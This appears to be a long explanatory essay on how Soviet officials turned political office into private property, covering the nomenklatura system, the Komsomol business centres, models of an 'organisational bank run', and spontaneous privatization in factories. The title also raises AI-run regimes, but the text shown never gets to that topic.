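# How Soviet officials turned political power into private property, and whether elites in an AI-run regime could do the same

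## The Soviet ruling elite and the claim that it gave up the system for property

The Soviet Union was a one-party state whose government owned the land and almost all of industry. It broke up in December 1991, and within a few years many of the people who had run its ministries, factories and official organisations owned banks, oil companies and steelworks. Scholars have attributed the collapse to economic decline, nationalism in the republics, and the decisions of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Another explanation is that officials stopped defending the system because its end would allow them to own what they had only administered.

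Critics of Soviet rule were already making parts of this argument in the 1930s. Its current versions contradict one another, and some well-known objections apply to only one of them. Knowing how Soviet officials got their posts and what came with them makes the dispute easier to follow.

### The nomenklatura

The Communist Party filled or approved every important post in the country. This arrangement was called *nomenklatura* in Russian, which Snegovaya (2023) translates as "system of names" in *Why Russia's Democracy Never Began*. The word came to mean both the posts and the people who held them.

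In practice it consisted of two sets of lists, which Matonyte (2002) describes in *Elites in Soviet and post-Soviet societies*. One set covered important posts in the party, the state and the official social organisations. The other named people whom the authorities thought fit to fill those posts, including a reserve of possible replacements. The party's Central Committee in Moscow kept the highest list. Its thirteen categories began with the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the party, and included ministers, ambassadors, newspaper editors, prosecutors, army officers down to division commander, and the directors of major industrial enterprises.

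Each official was on the list of one party body, which had appointed him and alone could dismiss him. According to the CIA's *Summary of Nomenklatura* (1984), a digest of a book by the Soviet defector Michael Voslensky, the Politburo appointed ministers and ambassadors, for example, while the Secretariat of the Central Committee appointed deputy ministers and the directors of institutes. Elections made little difference, because higher officials recommended the candidates. According to Snegovaya, the Secretariat picked in advance anyone who stood for secretary of a provincial party committee. No law ever set out these rules, and officials relied on secret instructions, individual party decisions and personal acquaintance with the candidates.

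Voslensky put the total at about 750,000 people. About 100,000 led the party, the trade unions and the Komsomol, the party's youth league, 150,000 ran the state administration, and 400,000 to 500,000 held key posts in the economy, science and education. With their families they numbered roughly three million, or 1.5 per cent of the population. More than half of the officials therefore worked in enterprises and institutes rather than in party committees, which put them close to the assets that later changed hands. The party-state elite, meaning the top holders of party, government, security and economic posts, was a far smaller group.

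An official who reached the list could usually expect to stay on it for life. Matonyte reports that between 1970 and 1974, more than half the members of Lithuania's Central Committee had already been in their positions for over ten years. Snegovaya stresses that anyone who showed disloyalty faced the threat of expulsion. The party seldom removed loyal people, but everything they had depended on their loyalty and on the party's survival.

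### Control without ownership

Salaries give a poor idea of what an official's post was worth. The CIA digest lists free holidays twice as long as an ordinary worker's, special food shops without queues, and better clinics. Staff near the top of the party also received coupons for the Kremlin canteen, where one portion could feed a family, and many exchanged them for baskets of food that Moscow's shops did not stock. Officials got flats more easily than other people, and often got a car and a country house too. They were already far better off in 1935, when, according to an estimate Milovan Djilas repeats in *The New Class* (1957), the average worker earned 1,800 roubles a year and the secretary of a district party committee received 45,000 in pay and allowances.

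Officials also controlled resources they did not consume. A minister could move money and materials between plants, and a factory director decided who worked in the factory and often who lived in its housing. Neither owned these assets. Leon Trotsky wrote in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936) that the Soviet bureaucracy had "neither stocks nor bonds" and that a bureaucrat could not pass on his rights in the state apparatus to his heirs. A director could not sell the factory, borrow against it or leave it to his children, and he lost control of it when he retired or fell from favour.

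Djilas thought this did amount to ownership. He used the Roman law definition of property as the use, enjoyment and disposition of material goods, and argued that the political bureaucracy did all three with nationalised property. He considered "state" and "social" property a legal fiction. His case is good for officials as a group, since nobody outside the group had any say over the nation's assets. It is much weaker for a single official, who could dispose of an asset only within the plan and only while his superiors kept him in place. Djilas conceded this when he wrote that in the new class nobody inherits anything except the ambition to climb higher.

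Officials could pass on their status indirectly. By the early 1980s, according to Voslensky, they were increasingly finding nomenklatura posts for their children. But a father who arranged such a post depended on colleagues to return the favour, and his son had to please his own superiors to keep the post. Private property can be inherited and kept without such goodwill, at least where courts enforce ownership.

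*Conversion of power into property* means using the control that comes with an office to gain ownership that outlasts the office.

### Trotsky, Djilas and Voslensky on what officials wanted

Trotsky, who had helped lead the 1917 revolution, was writing in exile as a bitter opponent of Stalin. He considered three futures for the Soviet Union. In the first, a revolutionary party overthrew the bureaucracy and kept the planned economy. In the second, a capitalist party took power and found "no small number of ready servants" among the existing administrators, directors and party secretaries. In the third, the bureaucracy stayed in power, but he thought even then it would eventually look for support in property. He argued that high officials would care about the form of ownership even if their incomes were safe, because their rights were unstable and they had children to provide for. "The right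 of testament is inseparable from the right of property," Trotsky wrote, and he thought directing a trust would not be enough for officials when they could own stock in it.

Trotsky's admirers have given this passage great weight. David North, a Trotskyist, wrote that events since 1985 had validated the hypothesis "to an astonishing degree". Trotsky got a good deal right, including that successful enterprises might turn themselves into stock companies once the plan was gone. But he also described a workers' revolution as a real possibility, and he expected that any return to capitalism would have to break the workers' resistance. Because he sketched several futures, one of them was fairly likely to resemble what happened.

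The timing is a bigger problem for this claim. If officials already wanted property in 1936 that they could pass on to their children, they still defended state ownership for another fifty years. Trotsky argued that they defended it because it was the source of their power and income, and because they feared the working class. So the wish to own property cannot by itself explain a collapse in 1991. Either what officials could get or what their posts were worth must also have changed.

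Djilas, once a senior leader of communist Yugoslavia, gives less support to the property argument than his reputation suggests. He thought that no class in history had been so single-minded in defending what it held as the ruling communist officials. They could not make their ownership lawful, because they ruled in the name of a classless society, and they could not renounce it without undermining themselves. He allowed that this contradiction might weaken the class from within, since only a few of its members enjoyed the real privileges. But he expected the class to hold on to its monopoly, and he doubted that a typical member thought of himself as an owner. If Djilas was right that officials already owned the country collectively, privatization gave them a safer legal form for what they had. They had a much stronger motive to abandon the system if, as Trotsky's view implies, privatization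 gave them property they did not already own.

Voslensky, a historian who had held nomenklatura posts before he defected to West Germany in 1972, argued that the Soviet ruling class owed its wealth to its power. In the summary by Kirkus Reviews (1984), the class "is wealthy because it is powerful". Savchenko, Prokofieva and Reshetilova (2024), in *Новий «паразитичний клас»* ("The New 'Parasitic Class'"), quote his portrait of a section head in the Central Committee, who would give up his Finnish furniture and even his Armenian cognac for the pleasure of giving orders. The section head does not mind that a famous writer has more money than he does, but he will never let that writer disobey him.

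Voslensky's portrait of officials who prized power above goods is hard to reconcile with the claim that they abandoned the system to get rich. Such people would trade office for property only if the office was losing its power or property had become a source of power. The portrait is satire by a defector, and Savchenko and colleagues complain that Voslensky relied too heavily on personal experience and idealised the West. Even so, it gives reason to count more than money when estimating what an official stood to lose.

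### From reform to break-up, 1985 to 1992

The property argument depends on the order of events. Snegovaya and Marandici (2024), in *Oligarchs, Political Ties and Nomenklatura Capitalism*, cover most of the turning points:

- **March 1985:** Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party and soon began the reforms known as perestroika.
- **1988:** A new law on state enterprises gave factory managers more say over output and earnings. The government also legalised cooperatives, in effect small private businesses.
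- **March 1990:** Russia, the largest of the fifteen Soviet republics, held its first relatively free legislative elections. In the same month the Soviet legislature struck the party's monopoly of power from the constitution.
- **June 1991:** Boris Yeltsin, formerly a regional party chief, won the Russian presidency.
- **August 1991:** Hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power and failed within three days.
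- **September 1991:** The Komsomol dissolved itself.
- **December 1991:** The Soviet Union broke up.
- **1992:** Yeltsin's government, with Yegor Gaidar in charge of the economy, freed most prices and began to sell state assets.

Officials therefore had three or four years, from the laws of 1988 to the official sales of 1992, when private business was legal and the state still owned nearly everything of value.

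### The argument in steps

The argument about property runs as follows.

1. Officials and managers controlled valuable assets that they did not own.
2. Gorbachev's reforms weakened the supervision that had kept them from taking those assets.
3. The same reforms created legal forms, such as the cooperative, in which an individual could hold what he took.
4. Ownership became worth more to many officials than their posts. An owner could sell an asset or bequeath it, and would keep it after a change of government.
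5. When the regime came under challenge, these officials did not defend it.

In the fourth step, each official had to compare what they expected to gain by abandoning the regime with what loyalty would have brought. The *exit incentive* is the first minus the second. It rises when property becomes easier to take and keep, or when the official's post loses value, even if property is no more attractive than before. Economic crisis, lower pay or the prospect of dismissal could each leave a loyal official with little reason to stay.

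There is a puzzle here about the group as a whole, because Russian output fell sharply in the 1990s. How could an elite profit from wrecking the economy it lived on? Lazarev (2001), in *Evolution and transformation of the Soviet elite*, offers a simple model. An elite takes an amount R of the country's output and spends I on the coercion it needs in order to take it, which leaves a net income of

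U = R − I.

When the elite forces people to work more than they would choose to, output rises and there is more to take. But people also resist more, so I rises. As an economy matures, each additional hour of forced work adds less output while the cost of coercion remains. Giving up forced labour may then raise U for the elite, because the saving on coercion can outweigh the lost output. Lazarev drew his curves to illustrate this possibility and did not estimate them from Soviet data, so the model resolves the paradox but is not evidence that the Soviet elite was in that position.

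Lazarev also asks why officials divided the assets among themselves instead of becoming a closed hereditary caste. He argues that a regime which had always promised advancement to ordinary people could not announce that they could no longer rise, whereas by 1991 the public was ready to accept private property. Privatization turned "the rights of office into property rights", and insiders had better information and connections during the sales.

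The move from the fourth step to the fifth is the hardest to establish. Many officials grew rich after 1991, but they could have profited from the collapse without causing it or wanting it. Some might also have failed to defend the regime because they had no orders or thought it was already lost.

### Plan, rush or adaptation

Accounts of the collapse that draw on these steps differ over what officials intended and when.

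The economist David Kotz and the journalist Fred Weir argue that much of the party-state elite deliberately chose capitalism, having concluded that it would serve them better than either the old system or a reformed socialism, and backed the leaders who would bring it in. Writing in the mid-1990s, Ozernoy and Samsonova make a related claim in *Political History of Russian Bureaucracy and Roots of Its Power*. They argue that the state bureaucracy, not the democratic movement, designed and carried out the reforms, and that it used talk of civil society and free markets as "a smoke screen". They trace this behaviour back to medieval Russia, which does little to explain why the change came when it did, since a bureaucracy that always pursues its own interest should have done the same in 1975.

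Marandici raises several objections to the deliberate version of the claim. One is that officials who foresaw the end of a regime that treated them so well would have prevented it. This objection is weaker than it seems because it assumes that they wanted the regime to last, which Kotz and Weir deny. The coup of August 1991 is a better objection. Some of the most powerful people in the country took great risks to stop the reforms, so the elite cannot all have made the same choice. The deliberate version can therefore be true only of a majority, or of a faction strong enough to decide the outcome.

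Marandici has even stronger evidence that private business was risky. Lenin's government tolerated private traders in the 1920s, but Stalin then suppressed them, and under Khrushchev the state executed a group of currency dealers. Mikhail Fridman, later one of Russia's richest men, moved to Prague for a time because he feared that hardliners would take power and prosecute entrepreneurs. These risks gave a comfortable official of fifty reason to hesitate before going into business. Marandici also doubts that party careers taught people how to run a business, although he makes an exception for industrial managers and foreign-trade officials. In Moscow, he writes, city officials got around the problem by steering state money to private entrepreneurs, rather like venture capitalists.

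Matonyte uses a comparison with Czechoslovakia to reject the claim that Soviet officials planned their gains in advance. The end of communism there took almost everyone by surprise, so officials had no chance to prepare a comfortable exit, and new laws then barred many of them from public posts. Yet they kept their social standing better than workers or peasants did. This shows that officials can keep their standing without a plan, but not that Soviet officials had none, since they had several years of warning and the Czechoslovaks had a few weeks.

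The political scientist Steven Solnick describes an unplanned rush that he calls an *organisational bank run*, in which officials hurry to seize an organisation's assets because they expect others to do so. Depositors may all want a failing bank to stay open and still withdraw their money. In the same way, an official could believe in the Soviet system and still strip his own office of its assets because he saw other officials doing it. The dangers that Marandici lists would shrink as more officials joined the rush, because a state has more difficulty punishing thousands of people than a few. Lazarev's position is close to Solnick's. He treats the elite's choice as rational "although not necessarily conscious", and describes the scramble that followed as a failure of coordination that left the elite with less than it could have had.

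On the third account, officials adapted to a collapse that had other causes. A fall in the oil price in the mid-1980s worsened the long-standing faults of the planned economy, food ran short even in Moscow, and by the early 1990s the central government could not pay its soldiers and security agents. Snegovaya describes this decline and argues that old elites then seized the most lucrative assets and positions. Taken alone, these events don't imply that officials had wanted capitalism beforehand. They had contacts and specialist knowledge, and they held on to what they could. Matonyte reports an intermediate possibility from other researchers, that conservatives may have resisted reform less because they could expect to come through it without heavy losses, even if they had planned nothing.

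### Evidence that would separate the versions

The three accounts lead to different expectations about the years before the collapse.

| Evidence | Deliberate choice | Rush | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials took assets | Before 1991, alongside political support for private ownership | Before 1991, slowly at first, then fast once the early takers went unpunished | Mostly after August 1991 |
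| What officials wanted beforehand | Capitalism, or at least private property | Often the old system, provided that others kept to its rules | No settled aim |
| Who dropped the regime | Those with the best prospects as owners | Those who saw colleagues taking assets | All kinds of officials, whatever their prospects |
| What early, certain punishment would have done | Delayed the change while the elite sought another route | Stopped the rush | Made little difference to the collapse |

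The timing of the transfers is the most useful evidence against the view that officials merely adapted to the collapse. If insiders had moved large sums and whole enterprises into private hands by 1990, they cannot have been responding only to the collapse, though their taking of assets may have been only a small part of its cause. Timing cannot show whether officials followed a plan or rushed to take what they could, since either would have put the taking early. Historians need minutes, letters or surveys from the time to learn what officials believed while they were acting. Memoirs are a poor substitute, because by the late 1990s former officials had good reason to present themselves as far-sighted reformers or as bystanders.

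Nobody can directly observe the effect of punishment in the Soviet Union. The closest test is a communist state, such as China, that opened its economy and kept its officials under discipline.

The most commonly cited evidence, that former officials later became rich, is the least useful for deciding among the three accounts, since all three would lead us to expect it. The number of former officials among the new rich also depends on who counts as an official. The Central Committee's list included the directors of major industrial enterprises, but Marandici leaves them out of the nomenklatura when he codes the careers of the post-Soviet rich, because he considers their jobs managerial rather than political. A factory director who ended up owning the factory therefore counts as a case of conversion under the party's definition but not under Marandici's.

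## The Komsomol: how officials took over their own organisation's assets

Komsomol officials were among the first people in the Soviet Union to go into business legally, starting almost five years before the country broke up. Their organisation enrolled people aged 14 to 28, ran summer camps and political clubs, and prepared its more ambitious members for party careers. At its peak in 1985 it had 42 million members, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Communist Youth League, Once a Haven for 42 Million* (1991).

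Many Komsomol members had little to do with the organisation. Viktor Mironenko (1987), its first secretary, admitted in *The Komsomol Diagnosis*, his report to that year's congress, that more than a million members a year drifted away without being removed from the rolls. Committees had admission quotas to meet and took whoever they could get. Solnick (1996) notes in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* that by 1984 more than half of those joining were fourteen-year-olds. Mironenko also conceded that the leaders in Moscow could no longer keep track of everything local organisations did, and that they had responded by centralising further. The congress now decided to give local organisations more freedom.

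### Permission to trade

The business side had started a little earlier, in July 1986, when the party's Central Committee accepted a Komsomol proposal for a national network of "centres for the scientific and technical creativity of youth". The sociologist Olga Kryshtanovskaya (2002), in *Бизнес-элита и олигархи* ("The Business Elite and the Oligarchs"), reconstructs the decrees that followed. Officially, the centres would put young engineers to work on production bottlenecks and new technology, and support themselves through contracts with state enterprises. A regulation of January 1987 set out how a centre should operate. On 13 March 1987 the Soviet government, the trade unions and the Komsomol issued a joint decree that placed the network under a national council, headed by a deputy chairman of the government. The decree also covered pay for the centres' staff and for the young people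 who carried out the contracts. More than sixty centres were open by December.

The right to pay people in cash was worth far more than any technology. Soviet enterprises had large sums in their bank accounts that they could not spend on wages, because the state limited each worker to his basic salary plus 50 per cent for a second job. A centre could get round the limit by signing a contract with the enterprise, perhaps for design work, and taking payment by bank transfer. The centre then hired a temporary "creative collective", paid its members in cash and kept a fee. Kryshtanovskaya puts the fee at 18 per cent of the contract in 1987 and 33 per cent in 1990. Some heads of centres filled these teams with relatives and friends who did no work, and promised the enterprise's managers a share.

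In August 1988 the government also exempted Komsomol businesses from customs duties and from income tax on part of their profits, and let them set their own prices for services. The Komsomol had secured a clause in that year's law on cooperatives that allowed its committees to sponsor cooperatives. The best-connected businesses could borrow foreign currency from the state. A firm that borrowed 1,000 dollars owed 650 roubles at the official exchange rate, but it could sell the dollars on the black market for nine or ten times as much and keep more than 5,000 roubles after repaying the loan. Kryshtanovskaya puts the profit at up to 1,000 per cent, slightly more than her exchange rates imply.

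The heads of 27 Moscow centres surveyed in 1989 were 31 years old on average. Before their appointment 45 per cent had been full-time Komsomol officials, and most of the others had worked in research institutes and design bureaus, mainly as Komsomol secretaries. In little more than two years the 27 centres signed contracts worth 240 million roubles. Most of the centres had no technical speciality and took on any kind of work, which suggests that they were selling access to cash.

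### Local committees keep their money

The congress of April 1987 also changed the Komsomol's internal finances. According to Solnick, the leadership first tested the new rules in 56 large local branches and extended them to the whole organisation over the next two years. By 1989 the budgets of the different levels of the hierarchy were almost completely separate.

Mori (2000), in *Komsomol under Perestroika*, explains why this pushed officials into business. To make local branches more active and win back young people, reformers gave the branches control over recruitment, spending and staff. But membership and income from dues were falling, and local committees that now had to cover their own costs needed another source of money to pay their employees. The student building brigades and youth housing projects, which the Komsomol had long run to supply labour to the state, became the basis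 for profit-making enterprises. Mori concludes that the organisation's collapse was an unintended result of measures meant to save it, not of a student revolt or obstruction by conservative officials.

Kazlou's *Новыя формы гаспадарчай дзейнасці Наваполацкага гаркама ЛКСМБ* ("New Forms of Economic Activity of the Novopolotsk City Committee") traces the same process through the archives of one Belarusian industrial town. Members were leaving in large numbers and refusing to pay dues, which had been the committee's main income. In April 1990 the committee approved a youth centre with its own bank accounts and the right to found cooperatives and enterprises. The committee was formally in charge, but the centre elected its own director and dealt with the committee by contract. The benefits to Novopolotsk's young people included a youth café and a rock festival. Kazlou reports that many Komsomol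 officials there later became entrepreneurs.

### Khodorkovsky and Menatep

The most successful centre was Menatep, in Moscow's Frunzensky district. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who later controlled the oil company Yukos, ran it with Leonid Nevzlin and Vladislav Surkov. *Commercial Banking Is Off and Running*, a December 1991 article in the Christian Science Monitor, dates Menatep's start as a Komsomol offshoot to 1986, before the joint decree.

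Khodorkovsky imported computer parts and then moved into banking. The state banks had lost their monopoly in 1988, and he founded Menatep, one of the first private banks to receive a commercial licence. According to The Moscow Times' *Banking Lessons for Future Oligarchs*, a Russian émigré in France put Menatep in touch with the financial firm Valmet in late 1988, and from 1989 Valmet's staff taught Menatep's young managers ordinary banking procedures and how to use offshore companies. By the end of 1991 Menatep was an international group that speculated in currencies and financed trade. The number of registered commercial banks had by then risen to almost 1,500, from 41 in January 1989.

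Khodorkovsky made this fortune mainly by using the Komsomol's legal privileges and connections, and did not need to take its buildings. He put the money he earned into a company that could outlive the organisation. Few others managed this. In *"Youth" or "Komsomol" Economy*, a sympathetic account of Komsomol businesses, Melitonyan (2018) estimates that no more than 5 to 7 per cent of those in Russia survived the Komsomol's end. Most of their managers left business altogether.

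### The leadership tries to regain control

By mid-1989 the Komsomol's own administrators in Moscow were warning of problems at its youth centres. The government was receiving complaints about centres that bought up computers and video recorders and resold them at inflated prices, and prosecutors had opened several criminal cases. On 7 August the Komsomol's secretariat ordered committees to reorganise their businesses, keep them out of the shadow economy and restrict them to an approved list of activities.

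The order had little effect. In the spring of 1990 Komsomol committees had some 4,000 businesses. About 600 science and technology centres were operating, along with more than 17,000 cooperatives that had started under Komsomol patronage and involved about a million people. Kryshtanovskaya writes that many of the businesses belonged to the Komsomol only in name. Melitonyan quotes internal estimates that their turnover for 1989 was likely 2.5 to 3 billion roubles.

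Gorbachev told the Komsomol's congress in April 1990 that a political organisation should not let itself be drawn into buying and reselling goods. The delegates replied with a resolution defending their tax exemptions, which they said protected more than 4,000 enterprises and 200,000 jobs. The government abolished the exemptions that year anyway. By then, according to Melitonyan, the successful firms could afford to pay tax and felt they no longer needed the Komsomol.

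The Komsomol's Central Committee also had its own investments in banks and joint-stock companies, and Solnick interprets its financial manoeuvres as an attempt to protect them from the disintegration around it. In a March 1991 interview with Solnick, Mironenko insisted that no republic's Komsomol could claim a share of these investments if it left the organisation. By then the Estonian and Lithuanian branches had already closed or broken away, and businessmen who had recently been officials were a familiar sight in the Baltic republics. In *Ex-Party Privateers*, the journalist Stephen Handelman described a man in a tailored suit in a Vilnius restaurant who had led the Komsomol there a few months earlier and now ran a large company.

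After the failed coup of August 1991, the Komsomol's leaders met in a Moscow hotel on 27 September. The next day, according to The Moscow Times' *The Young and Not So Young Komsomol*, the organisation voted itself out of existence. It had fewer than 20 million members left, but it still had over 100,000 full-time employees, a publishing house, a chain of youth hotels and 4,500 committees. The plan was to divide the money and property among about 23 successor organisations. A Moscow delegate told the Los Angeles Times, "There's a battle going on in the corridors." Young reporters from the Komsomol's own newspapers suspected that its leaders and commercial directors had arranged the dissolution to take over the assets. This was speculation and doesn't show who ended up with the hotels.

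### Solnick's model

Solnick treats the relationship between Moscow and the local committees as an agency problem. The Komsomol's leadership (the principal) relies on local officials (its agents) to use the organisation's resources for its purposes. But the officials have their own interests and know more than the leadership about what they are doing.

A company can judge a branch by its profits, but the Komsomol did not sell the political upbringing of teenagers. Its leaders in Moscow counted members instead, so local officials enrolled schoolchildren to raise the count. After the reforms, the leaders would also have had to track thousands of commercial contracts, most of them between two local bodies that each gained from keeping quiet.

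Ownership was also unclear. A committee's bank balance belonged to the Komsomol in some sense, but the committee decided how to spend it, and once budgets were separate it could argue that it had earned the money itself. An official with this kind of control can turn it into wealth only if he can move the asset out of the organisation. This is easy with money, but Solnick notes that it may not be possible with an intangible asset such as a reputation.

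A leadership that sees little can still keep order if officials expect it to punish anyone it catches. Solnick draws here on the "chain-store paradox" from game theory. A chain has shops in many towns and may face a local competitor in each. Starting a price war against a newcomer costs the chain more in that town than sharing the market would, but it might deter competitors elsewhere. If everyone knows that the chain cares only about profit, however, competitors have no reason to believe the threat. The chain gains nothing by fighting in the last town, where nobody is left to deter, so it has no reason to fight in the town before that, and so on back to the first. The threat becomes credible again if competitors see even a small chance that the chain always fights. A chain that cares only about profit then does well to fight early and keep them unsure, because giving way to a single newcomer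 would show that it doesn't always fight.

The Komsomol's leaders were in a similar position. Prosecuting one youth centre over a shipment of video recorders might cause a scandal more damaging than the loss itself, but if they let the matter drop, every other centre would learn to expect the same leniency.

Officials also learned from one another. The sociologists Victor Nee and Peng Lian had argued that opportunism spreads through a communist party when members see colleagues profit from it. Solnick adds that an official who sees several colleagues seize assets also has reason to think the organisation may not last. If it collapses while he is still loyal, he gets the "sucker's payoff" of losing his post after others have taken the assets.

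### A worked example

An inequality with illustrative numbers shows how these conditions work together. Suppose an official can seize an asset worth A. He faces an expected penalty P, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by what the punishment would cost him. If he stays loyal and the organisation survives, his post and prospects are worth V. The organisation survives with probability q, and if it collapses, a loyal official gets nothing. Loyalty pays if

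qV > A − P.

Suppose the asset is worth A = 10 and the post is worth V = 12. Because the post is worth more, an official who was certain that the organisation would survive would stay loyal without any threat of punishment. Now suppose he has an even chance of a punishment as bad as losing 12, so the expected punishment is P = 6. He stays loyal if 12q > 10 − 6, which means that q, the chance that the organisation survives, must exceed 0.33. If the chance of punishment drops to one in twelve, P falls to 1 and q must exceed 0.75. At q = 0.6, he would stay loyal in the first case but steal the asset in the second.

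A hypothetical example with five officials, who differ only in the asset each could seize, shows how a run develops. All five initially estimate q at 0.90, and each unpunished seizure lowers the remaining officials' estimates by 0.08.

| Asset the official could seize (A) | Loyal while q exceeds, if P = 6 | Loyal while q exceeds, if P = 1 | q when the official decides, if P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
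| 12 | 0.500 | 0.917 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.417 | 0.833 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.58 |

With P = 6, no official takes his asset. With P = 1, the official with the largest asset takes it, because q is 0.90, just below the 0.917 needed to keep him loyal. His departure lowers q to 0.82, which is too low to keep the second official loyal. The second departure leads the third official to leave, and eventually all five take their assets. Without the first official, the other four would have stayed, even with the weaker penalty.

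As a group, the five officials would have done better if all had stayed loyal. They take assets worth 50 and face expected penalties of 5, which leaves them with 45. By staying loyal, they could have expected 0.9 × 60, or 54. The fifth official gives up a post worth 12 for an asset worth 8.

The example understates the leadership's difficulty by holding P at 1 throughout, since the risk of punishment would shrink as more officials joined the rush.

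### How well the model fits the Komsomol

The order of events supports Solnick's explanation. Competitive elections for Komsomol officials might also have weakened Moscow's authority, but he points out that the Komsomol introduced them after the budget reforms had already set off the run on its assets.

The evidence on punishment also supports him, with a complication. In his 1987 report Mironenko said that the Komsomol had removed more than 3,000 officials in the previous five years. If it then employed about as many people as in 1991, that was 3 per cent of its staff, or well under 1 per cent a year. The offences he listed were mostly arrogance, lack of principle and drunkenness. More importantly, the usual penalty was dismissal, which deters an official only while he has no better job to go to. A district secretary with a profitable youth centre would have lost little by being dismissed.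 The new businesses weakened the penalty even if the leadership applied it as strictly as before.

The inequality fits the first years less well, because it assumes that an official has to choose between the asset and his post. Between 1987 and 1989 he could often have both, because the state had authorised the centres and running one was a Komsomol job. Handelman found as late as 1991 that about as many of the new entrepreneurs kept their official positions as gave them up. If an official can take the asset and keep his post, V is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. He then gains by taking the asset whenever A exceeds P, however confident he is that the organisation will survive. Much of the early money-making therefore did not depend on officials fearing a collapse, and the dollar loans alone would have tempted them even if the organisation had been healthy.

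The model fits events better from 1990, when the businesses had reason to leave. While the tax exemptions lasted, a firm benefited from remaining a Komsomol firm. The government withdrew the exemptions to rein in the businesses, but in terms of the inequality this lowered V and left P unchanged. Mironenko's threat to the breakaway republics had the right logic, since it would have penalised leaving, but it came after two of them had gone. The corridor bargaining of September 1991 looks most like a bank run, with delegates trying to secure a share before others did, though by then the organisation was about to close and was beyond saving.

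Kryshtanovskaya interprets the intentions differently. In her view, the nomenklatura used the "Komsomol economy" as an experiment, in which senior officials avoided personal involvement in risky ventures and chose young "authorised" people from the party's reserve to handle the state's money. She is right that the business began with permission from above, and the dated decrees she cites are stronger evidence on this point than anything in the model. An outsider who converted enterprise funds into cash in 1987 would have been committing a crime.

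Her evidence does not show a plan to give the assets away, and she herself writes that the party wrongly expected to stay in control. The clampdown of 1989 and the loss of the tax exemptions are hard to explain if the leadership was getting what it wanted. The survey of Moscow centres shows that their heads came from the Komsomol, but not that they were acting for older men. Her account and Solnick's can easily be combined. Party leaders gave officials a valuable privilege, and the officials found that nobody could take it back.

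### Does the Komsomol stand for the whole state?

Solnick thought the mechanism was general. His book on Soviet institutions also covers military conscription and the system that assigned graduates to jobs. His article extends the model to industry, the state budget and China, where the leadership kept its ability to monitor officials and its reputation for disciplining them.

The Komsomol was nevertheless an unusually easy place for a run to start, because its assets were liquid. In a review of Solnick's *Stealing the State*, the historian Stephen Kotkin observed that officials grabbed whatever was "fungible", meaning easily exchanged for something else, and that unlike depositors in a bank they had no rightful claim to it. Fees and bank balances are among the most fungible assets. A steelworks is much harder to take quietly, and an official on a draft board had no assets to take, though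 he could stop enforcing the draft.

Komsomol officials were also young. Most posts had an age limit, so officials had to move on before long. As long as they could expect a party career afterwards, this gave them good reason to behave, but it made their loyalty depend more on the party's prospects than on the Komsomol's. Older officials in the ministries had more to lose and less time to start again.

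Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, offers a way to carry the comparison over to the rest of the Soviet economy. In his model an agent who receives resources and an order can obey, shirk or steal. An obedient agent earns a wage w in every period. If he steals, he takes the resources to a private network, loses his position and gains an opportunity worth v to him, provided that his partners don't cheat him. Call the chance that they keep their word t. (Harrison uses other letters.) Obeying is better than stealing if

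w / (1 − δ) > tv,

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the agent gives to the future. With w = 1, a lifetime of obedience is worth 10 to an agent whose δ is 0.9 and only 2 to one whose δ is 0.5. An official who expects his career to end soon is closer to the second.

After 1987, the Komsomol stood out on the other side of the inequality. Harrison argues that for decades the Soviet state had held theft down partly by making private deals illegal. Thieves could not sue partners who cheated them, so large and complicated schemes were too risky, and t was low. Komsomol businesses, by contrast, could openly sign contracts and hold bank accounts. The reforms gave their managers a much better chance of keeping what they took, years before most other officials had that chance.

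Harrison's third option, shirking, describes most of the state better than theft does. An official with nothing to sell could still collect his salary and ignore his orders. Harrison thinks that the threat of punishment lost credibility in the decades after Stalin's death, and that the system collapsed when the cost of enforcing commands became too high. On this view, the entire state shared the Komsomol's weakness, but that weakness would usually have led to idleness rather than a rush for property.

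It is also doubtful how much the Komsomol contributed to the wider collapse. Kryshtanovskaya argues that by turning enterprise funds into cash, it added to a stock of money that people had nothing to spend on, which later fed inflation. Politically, though, the wider collapse mostly brought down the Komsomol in 1991, rather than the reverse. Vladimir Zyukin, the Komsomol's last leader, told the September conference that the organisation had to disband because the coup had left the party in ruins and the central government too weak to hold the country together.

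## Factories and ministries: how insiders took state assets before formal privatization

Soviet factories were worth far more than the Komsomol's businesses and were much harder to take. Each large plant belonged to a ministry in Moscow, which set its output plan, allotted its materials, took most of its profit and appointed its director. Yet between 1987 and 1991 many directors gained control of what their plants earned, and some gained a claim on the plants themselves. This was *spontaneous privatization*, in which insiders took state assets on their own initiative, before or outside a government privatization programme. The economist Simon Johnson described it in *Spontaneous Privatization in the Soviet Union* (1991), which he finished in June, two months before the coup. The paper draws on the Soviet press and on interviews at enterprises in 1990 and 1991.

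### What the laws allowed

Until the law on state enterprises took effect in January 1988, a ministry told each plant what to make and where to send it. The new law required plants to fill "state orders" first, but let them sell the rest of their output under contracts they arranged themselves and keep more of their profit. In the first year state orders still took up most of industrial output, so managers gained less freedom to sell than the law was meant to give them.

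Directors gained more from a change in how they were appointed. The 1987 law strengthened workers' councils and let employees elect their director, which made it harder for a ministry to replace one whose dealings it disliked. A new enterprise law withdrew the right to elect directors in 1990, but in Johnson's view the 1987 law had by then already begun to confuse the old system of control.

The 1988 law on cooperatives created a type of firm that escaped most of the remaining controls. A cooperative could hire workers, pay them what it liked, set its own prices and draw cash from its bank account. According to *KO-OPS*, a book about the cooperatives, officials had expected local authorities to decide which goods people lacked and find entrepreneurs to supply them, without disturbing the obligations of state enterprises. Many cooperatives existed only on paper at first. Interior Ministry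 figures in *KO-OPS* put the share of registered cooperatives in operation at 57 per cent at the start of 1989 and 84 per cent by the end of that year.

Some enterprises signed leases with their ministries in 1988, before there were any rules for leasing. The government approved the practice in April 1989 and issued guidelines in December. Typically, the employees collectively leased their own plant. They paid the ministry an agreed rent and kept the remaining income, and the lease could include a right to buy the assets. Because the rent was fixed, the ministry no longer had a claim to the plant's profits and lost most of its reason to check what the plant was doing.

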